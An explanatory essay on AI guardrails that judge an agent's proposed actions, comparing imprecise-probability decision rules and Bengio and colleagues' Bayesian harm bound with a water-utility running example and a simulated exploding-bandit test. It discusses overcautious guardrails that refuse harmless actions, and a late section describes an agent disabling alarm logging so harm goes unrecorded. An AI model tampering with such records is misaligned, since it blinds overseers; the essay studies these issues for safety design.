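Gamma-minimax allows the update because the worst-case expected loss is 100 for allowing it and 165 for refusing it. A guardrail that takes the worst case of the difference refuses, because a faulty update would add 0.09 to the probability of harm, twice the cutoff. Refusing avoids a possible extra loss of 45 but risks a possible extra loss of 155. This guardrail treats refusal as the safe default, which it is not in this example.

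A guardrail still needs to compare allowing an action with refusing it. If attackers may already be inside the utility's network, the probability of H might be as high as 0.3 whatever the agent does. A guardrail that checked only the upper probability of harm after allowing an action would then refuse everything at that utility, including actions with no effect on the pumps. Either of the two comparisons avoids this, and the latest guardrail design from Bengio's group makes a similar comparison with a single estimate.

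### Six rules applied to the same numbers

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares Gamma-maximin with several rivals. Its set-up requires that the decision not affect the uncertain fact. The guardrail's decision does affect H, so the uncertain fact here is whether the update would cause harm if someone installed it.

Suppose the credal set gives that fact a probability between 0.01 and 0.05, and the utility has five pumping stations. With losses in thousands of dollars, refusing the update costs 9 for each station left without the fix, and a harmful update costs 200 at each station it reaches. The guardrail could also approve a trial at one station. A fault there would spread to a second station unless a crew, which costs 1, kept watch.

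| Option | Loss if harmful | Loss if harmless | Expected loss at 0.01 | Expected loss at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow at all five stations | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Refuse | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Trial with a crew | 237 | 37 | 39 | 47 |
| Trial without a crew | 436 | 36 | 40 | 56 |

Gamma-minimax compares the last column and refuses, because 45 is the smallest of the worst cases.

Interval dominance rejects an option only if its minimum expected loss is above some other option's maximum. The smallest maximum expected loss is 45, and no option's minimum is above that, so interval dominance rejects none of the four.

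Maximality rejects an option if some other single option has a smaller expected loss under every member of the set. The trial with a crew has a smaller expected loss than the trial without one whenever the probability of harm is above 0.005. Every probability in the set is above that, so the trial without a crew is rejected. The other three options remain. Allowing has a smaller expected loss than the trial with a crew only up to a probability of about 0.046, and refusing does only above 0.04.

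E-admissibility keeps the options that are best under at least one probability in the set. Allowing is best when the probability is below 0.045, and refusing is best when it is above. The crewed trial is never best, so it is not E-admissible.

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes each option's worst and best cases using a weight that the designer chooses. With a weight of one half on the worst case, allowing the update scores 30, the crewed trial 43, refusing 45 and the trial without a crew 48. The guardrail allows the update because that option has the lowest score. It would refuse only if the weight on the worst case were above 0.875.

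Minimax regret selects the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse an option is than the best option under the same member of the set. The regret is at most 5 for allowing (50 against 45), up to 35 for refusing (45 against 10), and up to 29 and 30 for the two trials, so minimax regret also allows the update.

| Rule | Allow and refuse only | All four options |
|---|---|---|
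| Gamma-minimax | Refuse | Refuse |
| Interval dominance | No verdict | No verdict, all four survive |
| Maximality | No verdict | No verdict, trial without a crew rejected |
| E-admissibility | No verdict | No verdict, both trials rejected |
| Hurwicz, weight of one half | Allow | Allow |
| Minimax regret | Allow | Allow |

If the only choices are to allow or to refuse at a fixed loss C, minimax regret and Hurwicz with a weight of one half both amount to comparing C with the midpoint of the interval. The midpoint here is 0.03, which is below 0.045.

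Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all match expected utility when the set of probabilities has one member. Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is maximal, every maximal option survives interval dominance, and the Gamma-minimax choice is always maximal. If there are only two options, E-admissibility and maximality coincide.

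The Gamma-minimax choice need not be E-admissible, however. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Gamma-maximin picks an option that yields 2.35 however the coin lands, although no probability in the range makes that option the best. Choosing at random between two of the other options, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, yields 2.4 on average either way. The crewed trial has the same weakness. A guardrail that allowed the update with a probability of one in five and otherwise refused it would have an expected loss exactly 1 below the crewed trial's at every probability of harm. The table leaves out what the engineers would learn from a trial, which may be the best reason to hold one.

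### Allow, refuse or undecided

For a guardrail that can only allow or refuse, and whose refusals have a fixed loss, interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility all lead to the same three-way rule:

- allow if the upper probability of harm is below C
- refuse if the lower probability of harm is above C
- otherwise treat the case as undecided.

The two experts' catastrophe probabilities, 0.15 and 0.20, would lead to a refusal because both are above 0.045. The five hypotheses about the update leave the case undecided because their harm probabilities range from 0.001 to 0.9. Gamma-minimax refuses in both cases, so an engineer who saw only the refusals could not tell that the first case calls for dropping the plan and the second for gathering more evidence. Troffaes notes that the lists of surviving options get shorter as the set of probabilities shrinks. Gamma-maximin usually names a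 single option even when nothing is known about the probabilities.

Being undecided differs from being indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a small improvement to one option breaks a tie between options you like equally, but may not settle a choice between options you can't compare. For example, if the loss from refusing the update falls from $45,000 to $44,000, C falls to 0.044, which is still within an interval from 0.01 to 0.05.

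If an undecided guardrail refuses by default, it allows the same actions as Gamma-minimax, except when the upper probability exactly equals C. The guardrail can also pay for a review. Suppose an engineer charges $5,000 and always finds out whether the update is harmful. The expected loss, in thousands of dollars, is 5 plus 45 times the probability of harm, so it ranges from 5.45 to 7.25 across the set. Review has a lower expected loss than allowing, refusing or either trial for every probability in the set, so all six rules would choose it. Real reviewers are less reliable, and a review like the one by the paid testers in Anthropic's study would be worth far less than $5,000 to the utility.

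The statistician James Berger championed a related approach, robust Bayesian analysis, which uses a set of priors as a sensitivity check. You carry out the ordinary Bayesian calculation with every prior that seems reasonable and see whether the decision changes. If all the results lie on the same side of C, every prior in the set leads to the same decision, and nobody has to defend a particular one.

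In the earlier case of the trial logs, the prior probability of "bad" lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and each batch is three times as probable if the update is sound. After two batches, the probability of harm ranges from about 0.008 to 0.061, so the decision depends on the prior. After three batches, it ranges from about 0.003 to 0.022, and every prior in the set leads the guardrail to allow the update.

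The check can also work backwards from the decision to the prior. After three batches, the guardrail would refuse only if the prior probability of "bad" had been above about 0.68. It is easier to argue that 0.68 is too high than to defend any particular figure between 0.1 and 0.5. The argument still depends on the harm probabilities assumed for bad and sound updates and on the threefold ratio, so the check would have to vary those too.

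Some papers use "robust Bayes" for Gamma-minimax itself, including *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026). Its classifier builds a credal set from the training examples that resemble the case at hand, so the set is wider when there are few of them. A plausibility threshold determines how well a distribution must fit those examples to stay in the set. The strictest threshold keeps only the best-fitting distribution, while the loosest keeps every distribution and turns the rule into Abraham Wald's minimax, which considers only the worst possible outcome. A guardrail with the loosest threshold would refuse every action that could conceivably do harm, as long as L was greater than R.

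### Ellsberg's urn and the axioms behind the worst case

Why should anyone judge options by their worst case instead of an average? The best-known formal answer is an article that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, published in 1989. They list conditions on a person's preferences between bets and prove that anyone who meets them behaves as if applying maxmin expected utility to some set of probabilities. Bets here can include mixtures, in which a random device with known odds determines which of two bets you hold. In words, the conditions are:

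- You can rank any two bets, and your rankings are transitive.
- If you prefer one bet to another, you still do after someone mixes each with the same sure prize in the same proportion.
- Small enough changes in a mixture do not reverse a strict preference.
- If one bet is at least as good as another whatever happens, you like it at least as much.
- If you like two bets equally, you like a mixture of them at least as much as either.

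A sixth condition, that you are not indifferent between all bets, makes the set of probabilities unique.

Ellsberg's urn, with its 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion, shows how the second and fifth conditions work. Suppose a winning bet pays $100. A bet on red has an expected value of $33. A bet on blue could be worth anything from $0 to $67, so its worst case is $0, and the same is true of a bet on yellow. Now suppose you flip a fair coin to choose between betting on blue and betting on yellow. This mixture is worth $33 however many of the 60 are blue, because fewer blue marbles means more yellow ones. Mixing the two bets removes the uncertainty about the odds, so someone averse to unknown odds prefers the mixture.

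Ordinary expected utility strengthens the second condition so that mixing with any bet, not just a sure prize, leaves your preference unchanged. Someone who prefers red to blue would also have to prefer a half-and-half mixture of red and yellow to one of blue and yellow. But the red-and-yellow mixture is worth $17 in the worst case, while the blue-and-yellow mixture is always worth $33, so someone who judges by the worst case reverses their preference. The weaker condition permits this because a bet on yellow can offset a bet on blue, and a sure prize can't.

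Guardrails can hedge in the same way. In the earlier example, where either the update is faulty or attackers are using the old flaw, allowing the update had a worst case of 100 and refusing it had a worst case of 165. If losses grow in proportion to the number of stations, installing the update at three of the five has expected losses of 82 under one hypothesis and 72 under the other. Its worst case of 82 is lower than that of allowing or refusing the full installation, but a guardrail limited to those two answers cannot choose this option.

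Gilboa and Schmeidler show that worst-case reasoning over a set of probabilities can be consistent, but their set comes from the person's preferences and need not match any evidence. Someone with little evidence could have the same set as someone with plenty who dislikes uncertainty about probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler's first condition also requires the person to rank every pair of bets, which rules out being undecided.

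According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some experiments have found the pattern in Ellsberg's urn less often than researchers expected. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories have not shown Ellsberg's choices to be a rational response to unknown odds. He argues that a rational person facing such odds aims for robustness and doesn't try to avoid ambiguity as such. In his view, robust choices depend on context and may legitimately break standard rules of consistency. Under minimax regret, for example, adding an option that nobody picks can change which of the others has the smallest maximum regret.

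### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person never has imprecise probabilities. Suppose you know that someone will offer you two bets on whether it will rain, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Accepting both earns you $5 whether or not it rains, so rejecting both is a mistake, however likely you think rain is.

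If your probability of rain spans 0.1 to 0.8, bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Maximality and E-admissibility permit you to reject each one, so they permit you to reject both. A stricter rule, such as betting by the midpoint of the interval, avoids this mistake. But under that rule, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to you, and Elga asks why evidence too vague to fix a probability should fix a price. The same objection applies to minimax regret wherever it reduces to the midpoint rule.

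Elga considers three more ways to avoid this problem. You could narrow your probabilities after each choice, but then rejecting bet A would change your opinion about the rain without any new evidence. You could plan to accept bet B after rejecting bet A, or you could judge whole sequences of choices instead of single ones. He objects that someone who cares only about money faces the same possible gains and losses from bet B whether or not anyone offered bet A earlier, so rationality cannot require different answers in the two cases.

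A guardrail that judges one action at a time can make this mistake. For example, it might evaluate two changes to the pump schedule. One saves $15,000 if demand stays low and loses $10,000 if it rises, and the other does the reverse. With the same interval for the probability that demand will rise, each change has a negative worst-case expected value, so the guardrail refuses both, although making both would save $5,000 for certain. The gap between buying and selling prices in Walley's theory also permits refusing both.

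Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maxmin expected utility against Elga's argument, and Elga (2012) accepts in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the rule escapes it. Someone who follows the rule and looks ahead knows that they would accept bet B after accepting bet A, because the two bets together guarantee $5, while bet A alone could have an expected loss of $5. They also know that they would reject bet B after rejecting bet A and end with nothing, so the rule requires them to accept bet A. A guardrail could reason this way only if it knew which actions were coming and kept track of what it had already allowed.

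In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that any two goods are comparable, which few people believe. Even if Elga is right, a guardrail doesn't need to be perfectly rational. Losing $5,000 may be an acceptable price for a rule that rarely allows harm. The practical remedy for such losses is to let an agent submit related actions as one plan.

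### Paying to avoid free information

In his errata, Elga also mentions a drawback of maxmin expected utility, crediting Seidenfeld and Isaacs for the point. The rule sometimes requires you to pay to avoid relevant information.

The unreliable monitoring tool from the discussion of dilation shows why. Before it makes a prediction, the probability of H is exactly 0.02, so the expected loss is $20,000 for allowing the update and $45,000 for refusing it. The tool may be right as little as a quarter of the time, and either prediction raises the upper probability of H above the cutoff. The guardrail therefore refuses after either prediction, although it would have allowed the update without one. If the guardrail could foresee this, Gamma-minimax would have it pay up to $25,000 to keep the tool switched off.

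Gamma-minimax can favour one action before the tool makes its prediction and another afterwards. Beforehand, the guardrail can compare complete plans. Allowing the update whatever the tool predicts has an expected loss of 20. Following the tool's advice has a worst expected loss of about 48, when the tool is right only a quarter of the time. Always refusing has a loss of 45. So Gamma-minimax favours ignoring the tool and allowing the update. Once the prediction has arrived and the guardrail has conditioned every probability distribution in its set on it, the same rule favours refusing. Troffaes reports that Seidenfeld compared Gamma-maximin with E-admissibility and argued against Gamma-maximin for sequential decisions.

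One reply is to choose the plan in advance and stick to it. For people, Elga finds this unconvincing, because someone who cares only about money has no reason to honour an old plan that no longer looks best. The reply is stronger for a guardrail, whose designers can fix its responses before it runs. But a fixed plan covers only the evidence that somebody anticipated, and it is uncomfortable to tell a guardrail to ignore a monitoring tool's warning. Better evidence about the tool can also remove the conflict. With these figures, following the tool has a smaller expected loss than ignoring it only if the tool is right at least about 70% of the time. If testing can show that, the best plan and the later decisions agree. Showing only that the tool is right at least half the time is not enough, because the best plan would still be to ignore it, but the guardrail would still refuse after a prediction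 of harm.

### How far one extreme member can sway the verdict

Under Gamma-minimax, a single member of the set can determine the decision. Adding hypothesis 5, that the code comes from an attacker, to the set that ran from 0.01 to 0.05 widens the interval to 0.01 to 0.9. The guardrail's worst expected loss from allowing the update then rises from 50 to 900, however many other members the set has. Anyone who can add a hypothesis to the list could therefore block a security fix.

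Switching to a less pessimistic rule helps little, because the alternatives that always give a verdict also depend only on the ends of the interval. In the choice between allowing and refusing, minimax regret refuses, because it compares C with the interval's midpoint, which has moved from 0.03 to 0.455. The Hurwicz rule allows the update only if the designer puts a weight of less than about 0.04 on the worst case. The three-way rule refuses only if every member gives harm a probability above C, so the extreme member can prevent a verdict but can't force a refusal.

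Defenders of the worst case can reply that this sway is intentional, because the one member that predicts harm may be right. That reply holds only for members that belong in the set, so it depends on a test of membership. Sets built by ε-contamination provide a crude test, since they cap an extreme distribution's share at ε. Elga describes a subtler proposal by Gärdenfors and Sahlin, which gives each probability distribution a reliability score, discards those that score too low, and applies maxmin expected utility to the rest. Someone must still choose the cutoff, and Bengio and colleagues base their version of it on each hypothesis's posterior weight.

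## Refusing on the most alarming plausible hypothesis: the Bayesian harm bound

Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that keeps the hypotheses with enough weight once the evidence is taken into account, finds the highest probability of harm that any of them gives the proposed action, and refuses if that probability is above C. In their committee example, the members now differ in credibility, and an alarming estimate counts only if it comes from a credible enough member. If refusing has a fixed loss, the rule amounts to Gamma-minimax over all mixtures of the plausible hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues presented the proposal at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, with proofs of when the highest probability is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

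### Pessimistic agents and cautious imitators

The proposal builds on earlier work by Michael Cohen, one of its lead authors. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns from rewards. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total. It then chooses the course of action with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. With β at 0.9, an agent facing the five hypotheses about the water utility's update would consider hypotheses 1 to 3.

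Cohen and Hutter wanted to prevent disasters that the designers had not thought to describe. For any event that has never happened, such as the agent switching off every pump at once, their proof imagines a copy of the true model that agrees with it until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever after. Until then, both models fit the data equally well, so the copy's weight stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the copy is always among the models the agent considers, and any plan that causes the event looks worthless to the agent. The agent then does something else or lets a trusted mentor choose.

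Cohen and Hutter use this argument to show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event by its own choice, provided its models are rich enough to recognise the event. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would and asks for help less and less often. They acknowledge that the calculation is feasible only with very simple models.

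The rule for choosing plausible hypotheses comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which introduces an AI that copies a human demonstrator. The AI keeps a set of credible models of the demonstrator (a parameter α controls the set's size) and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the AI uses the remainder as its probability of asking the demonstrator what to do.

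Cohen and colleagues tested it on an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with 531,441 possible models of her choices and α set at 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the AI asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever quit. They name two main weaknesses. The set of models must include the true one, and choosing α well requires an estimate of the true model's prior weight, which they can offer no general guidance on making.

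In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), Bengio applied the same kind of caution to checking an AI's actions, proposing to reject any action that a plausible hypothesis predicts would cause major harm. In practice, a computer would search for a hypothesis whose posterior weight times its harm probability exceeds a threshold. For the water utility, the largest product is 0.024, from hypothesis 4. The posterior average is the sum of all these products, so no single product can exceed it, and the threshold has to be well below C for this test to be more cautious than the posterior-average test.

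### When the data are independent

Suppose first that the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so they all come from one unchanging distribution. A theorem by Joseph Doob implies that the true hypothesis's weight approaches 1 as data accumulate, provided that it is on the list with a prior weight above zero and no two hypotheses are the same distribution. From some point on, it therefore has a higher weight than any other hypothesis.

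The guardrail for this case finds the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and compares that hypothesis's harm probability with C. Bengio and colleagues prove that this figure is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm. Write w for a hypothesis's weight and p for its harm probability, with the label "true" for the true hypothesis and "pick" for the one the guardrail picks. The pick has the largest product, so

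w(pick) × p(pick) ≥ w(true) × p(true).

Once the true hypothesis has the highest weight, replacing w(pick) with w(true) can only make the left side larger:

w(true) × p(pick) ≥ w(true) × p(true).

Dividing by w(true) leaves p(pick) ≥ p(true).

For the water utility, the pick is hypothesis 4, so the guardrail uses 0.6 as its bound on the probability of harm and refuses the update. But the inequality is guaranteed only if the true hypothesis has at least as much weight as the pick. Hypothesis 5 (code from an attacker) has a weight of 0.01, less than hypothesis 4's 0.04. If hypothesis 5 is true, the probability of harm is 0.9, which exceeds the bound.

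The theorem gives no date from which the bound holds. Hypotheses that make similar predictions take a long time to separate. If hypothesis 1 is true and the engineers learn only whether each trial installation causes harm, it takes about 680 installations on average for the weight of hypothesis 1 relative to hypothesis 2 to grow a hundredfold. Against hypothesis 4, which predicts harm 60% of the time, it takes about five. Once the theorem guarantees the bound, the most probable hypothesis is the true one, so a guardrail could use that hypothesis's figure. The cautious choice therefore helps mainly before then, when the theorem doesn't guarantee the bound.

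### When each observation can depend on the last

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues therefore also prove a bound that allows any dependence between observations. The earlier bound relied on the true hypothesis ending up with the most weight, but this one requires only that the true hypothesis is unlikely to lose much of its weight.

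The proof follows the inverse of the true hypothesis's weight, 1/w. When an observation arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies w by the probability that the true hypothesis gave to the observation, and divides it by the average probability that all the hypotheses gave to it, weighted by their current weights. The inverse changes by the same factor turned upside down:

new 1/w = old 1/w × (average probability of the observation) ÷ (true probability of the observation).

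The expected value of the new inverse is the sum of each possible value times its true probability. The true probabilities cancel, leaving the old inverse times the sum of the average probabilities, and that sum cannot exceed 1. So 1/w never rises in expectation, whatever has happened so far. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a supermartingale.

Suppose hypothesis 4 (the disabled shutdown logic), which has a weight of 0.04, is true. A trial installation then causes harm with probability 0.6, although the average probability of harm over the five hypotheses is only 0.0411.

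| Result of the trial | True probability | New weight of hypothesis 4 | New inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.6 | 0.584 | 1.71 |
| No harm | 0.4 | 0.017 | 59.93 |

The expected inverse is 0.6 × 1.71 + 0.4 × 59.93, which is 25 again. A misleading result can cut the true hypothesis's weight by more than half, but the possible gains balance the losses in the expected inverse.

The next step is an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a quantity is never negative and never rises in expectation, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. Suppose you buy the share and plan to sell if the price ever reaches 20 times what you paid. If the chance of that were higher than one in 20, you would profit on average, which contradicts the assumption.

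The inverse reaches 20 times its starting value exactly when the weight falls to a twentieth of its starting value. In general, for any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true hypothesis's weight never falls below δ times its prior. If hypothesis 4 is true and starts at 0.04, its weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.002. This happens soonest if the first four trials are all harmless, which has a probability of 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%.

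The limit cannot be much tighter in general. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.1 and its only rival has a prior of 0.9. The true hypothesis gives the first observation a probability of 0.05, the rival gives it a probability of 1, and both give the same probabilities to all later observations. If that first observation occurs, the true hypothesis's weight falls to about 0.0055 and stays there, just above the limit of 0.005 for δ = 0.05.

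This result gives a crude bound on harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability is at most the largest product of a hypothesis's weight and its harm probability, divided by δ times the true hypothesis's prior. If the five weights are the priors for the next stage of evidence, hypothesis 4 is true and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.024 ÷ 0.002 = 12, which is vacuous because no probability is above 1.

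### The plausible set

A more useful bound comes from restricting attention to a plausible set. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. The set is always finite if α is above 0, even if the original list is infinite. Bengio and colleagues then prove that if

α < δ × prior weight of the true hypothesis,

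the highest harm probability in the plausible set is at least as high as the true one, at every step and for every proposed action, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The total weight of any group of hypotheses is at most 1, so any hypothesis with weight at least α belongs to the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's weight never falls below δ times its prior, which is more than α. When this holds, the true hypothesis stays in the set, so the highest figure in the set is at least as high as its own.

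A guardrail that satisfies the condition has a probability of at most δ of ever allowing an action whose true harm probability is above C. Designers do not need to correct for the number of actions the guardrail checks. But the bound applies to each action separately, and small risks add up. With C at 0.045, an agent could take 100 allowed actions, each with a harm probability just under C. If harm from each action is independent, the chance of at least one harm is about 99%. Limiting the total risk would require a much lower C or a risk budget that allowed actions use up.

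### The five hypotheses again

The five hypotheses about the water utility's update have weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. Each hypothesis's share is its weight divided by the sum of that weight and all larger ones. Hypothesis 2 therefore has a share of 0.25/0.85, or 0.294, and hypotheses 3, 4 and 5 have shares of 0.105, 0.040 and 0.01. As α falls, each hypothesis enters the set when α reaches its share.

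| Value of α | Hypotheses in the set | Highest harm probability | Decision with C = 0.045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.001 | Allow |
| 0.2 | 1 and 2 | 0.01 | Allow |
| 0.1 | 1 to 3 | 0.05 | Refuse |
| 0.03 | 1 to 4 | 0.6 | Refuse |
| 0.01 | 1 to 5 | 0.9 | Refuse |

When α is 0.3, the "bound" of 0.001 is about a fortieth of the posterior average of 0.0411. Taking the highest figure in a set does not guarantee caution, because a small set can leave out the hypotheses that contribute most of the average. The plausible set counts a hypothesis fully or not at all, whereas the posterior average gives every hypothesis some influence.

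None of the values in the table satisfies the theorem's condition for every hypothesis. For the guarantee to hold if hypothesis 5 is true, with δ at 0.05, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. Every hypothesis is then in the set, so the guardrail starts by using the highest harm probability on the list.

This rule, like the one that discards hypotheses with a poor fit, can change its answer as evidence accumulates. If α is 0.0004 and every installation on the test system is harmless, hypothesis 5 drops out of the set after two trials, hypothesis 4 after six and hypothesis 3 after 118, and the guardrail then allows the update. If hypothesis 3 were true, the probability of 118 harmless installations in a row would be about 0.2%.

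A guardrail using the posterior average would have allowed the update before the first trial. Running the 118 trials means the utility doesn't have to trust a weight of 0.04 over one of 0.05, but it still has to assume that no true hypothesis started with a weight much below 0.01.

### How small α has to be

The condition on α becomes harder to meet as the list of hypotheses grows. If 1,024 hypotheses start with equal weights, each has a prior of 1/1,024. For δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, about 0.000049. Setting α at 0.001 or more gives no guarantee, because δ would have to exceed 1.

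Before any evidence arrives, all 1,024 hypotheses have the same weight, so the hypothesis in position n of such a list has 1/n of the total weight of itself and those above it. With α at 0.1, the set therefore contains only ten hypotheses, and which ten depends on how the computer breaks ties. With α at 0.000049, the set contains all 1,024.

Designers can't calculate the right α from the theorem, because it depends on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, which they have not identified. They can only choose a value that covers every hypothesis with at least some minimum prior weight. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a period of supervised observation and treating the posterior at its end as the new prior. The true hypothesis's weight may be much higher by then, which permits a larger α. This helps if many wrong hypotheses make bad predictions during that period, but not if those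 hypotheses differ from the truth only later.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated game called the exploding bandit. A bandit is a set of levers, called arms, that give random rewards. This one had ten arms, each with a known pattern of ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features counted. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that counted, and each pull added random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible lists was a hypothesis, and the agent gave them all equal priors.

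If a reward was above a threshold E, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set E to an estimate of the best arm's average reward across many random games, which is about 4.1. An arm with an average reward of E would explode half the time, and an arm with an average two points lower about 2% of the time. The most rewarding arms were therefore the most dangerous. The researchers chose this conflict to represent cases where something a user wants, such as profit, is at odds with safety.

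An episode lasted up to 25 pulls. The agent preferred arms with higher expected rewards but chose with some randomness, and a guardrail removed the arms it judged too dangerous. If it removed all ten, the episode ended. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each of four kinds of guardrail at several values of C:

- one that used the rule for independent data, although the data were not independent
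- one that used the highest harm probability in the plausible set, with various values of α
- one that used the posterior average
- one that cheated by using the hidden list itself.

With small α, the plausible-set guardrail refused almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. Before the first pull, an arm with four of the ten features has a posterior average harm probability of about 0.07, so a guardrail that uses the average allows it when C is 0.1. But under one of the 1,024 hypotheses, all ten features count, and the arm has an average reward of 4 and explodes with a probability of about 0.45. If α is small enough that the plausible set includes every hypothesis, the guardrail initially allows only arms with at most two features, and more than half of all episodes would end without a single pull.

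With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely refused and the bandit often exploded. Raising α increased the agent's reward up to a point, but with C at 0.1 and a high α, explosions ended so many episodes early that the reward started to fall. With middling values of α, the guardrail performed much like the one that used the posterior average, sometimes doing worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better on both. The guardrail for independent data was about as cautious as the plausible-set guardrail with a small α. The posterior-average guardrail had no explosions with small C and many with larger C. Even the cheating guardrail had many explosions when C was 0.1, since 25 pulls that each had a harm probability of 0.1 would lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

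The researchers also measured the bound's coverage, meaning how often it was at least as high as the true harm probability, while the agent pulled arms at random for 10,000 episodes with no refusals and no explosions. For larger values of α, coverage was far higher than the theorem guarantees. But this was due to the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, large values of α usually gave bounds that were too low. Coverage averaged over all actions can therefore hide failures on the actions a guardrail most needs to stop, so anyone testing such a bound should report coverage separately for dangerous actions.

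The experiment confirms that α trades explosions against needless refusals, but it does not show that the plausible set beats the posterior average. It could not easily have shown this, because the researchers drew each hidden list at random from the distribution that the guardrails used as their prior, so the posterior average was calibrated by design. The main reason to prefer a worst case is doubt about the weights, and here the weights were exactly right. A more informative test would give the guardrails a wrong prior, such as one that puts too little weight on the lists under which many features count.

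### Tampering with the record of harm

A guardrail can learn which actions are harmful only if something records harm, and the record can fail. Bengio and colleagues don't require developers to define harm exactly, but they do require a source of data about it. They leave the design of that source to future work, though they do consider what happens if an agent interferes with it.

Two hypotheses can agree on everything except the meaning of H. Under the "real harm" hypothesis, H means that harm occurred. Under the "recorded harm" hypothesis, H means that the record shows harm. As long as the recording system works, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so evidence never changes the ratio of their weights. If the system fails, the data follow the record rather than the actual harm, so the weight of the real-harm hypothesis tends to fall, perhaps sharply. Collecting more data therefore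 won't help the guardrail learn the right meaning of H, and may shift weight toward the wrong one.

Suppose an agent at the water utility proposes changing the pressure alarms so that they no longer log pressure losses. Under the real-harm hypothesis, the probability of harm is 0.1, because operators might miss a real failure. Under the recorded-harm hypothesis, it is practically zero, because the log would show no pressure loss. If the hypotheses have posterior weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the average probability of harm is 0.02, and a guardrail that uses this average allows the change. A plausible-set guardrail with α at 0.1 includes both hypotheses, so it uses the higher probability, 0.1, and refuses.

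This protection resembles Cohen and Hutter's argument about unprecedented events. A hypothesis that treats tampering as harmful loses no weight relative to its rival until tampering occurs, so with a small enough α it probably stays in the set, and the guardrail can prevent the first case. Once a real loss of pressure has gone unlogged, the protection weakens. If the real-harm hypothesis gave that clean log a probability of only 0.01, its weight would fall from 0.2 to about 0.0025, and a guardrail with α at 0.1 would drop it. The argument also assumes that the real-harm hypothesis was included from the start and counted tampering with the record as harm.

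### Overcaution

The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is whether a guardrail can avoid underestimating harm without greatly overestimating it. They note that some simple hypotheses may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions.

For any new kind of action, Cohen and Hutter imagine a copy of the true hypothesis that agrees with it about everything so far but predicts that this action ends in disaster. No past data can count against the copy, so its weight stays at a fixed fraction of the true hypothesis's, say one thousandth. Even after the evidence has eliminated every other rival, the guardrail drops the copy only if α is above about 0.001. But if the true hypothesis had a prior of 0.01, guaranteeing that it stays in the set with δ at 0.05 requires α to be below 0.0005. With α that low, the copy also stays in the set, and the guardrail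 refuses the new action however much harmless experience it has.

Whether this happens depends on how much prior weight the designers give to such alarming copies. Bengio's 2024 post suggests a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. Under that prior, a copy's weight falls below one two-thousandth of the truth's if it takes about 11 extra bits to describe. A specific and arbitrary exception would probably take more than that, but "any action of a new kind is disastrous" might take less. Designers don't need to discourage such hypotheses to keep the guarantee, since adding them can only raise the bound.

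Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions, as in Cohen and Hutter's work. If an engineer installs a new kind of update and nothing goes wrong, that result rules out the copy that predicted certain disaster. This works for actions that a careful person would be willing to try first. It is less effective against copies that predict a delayed disaster, or one that happens only when an AI, rather than a person, acts.

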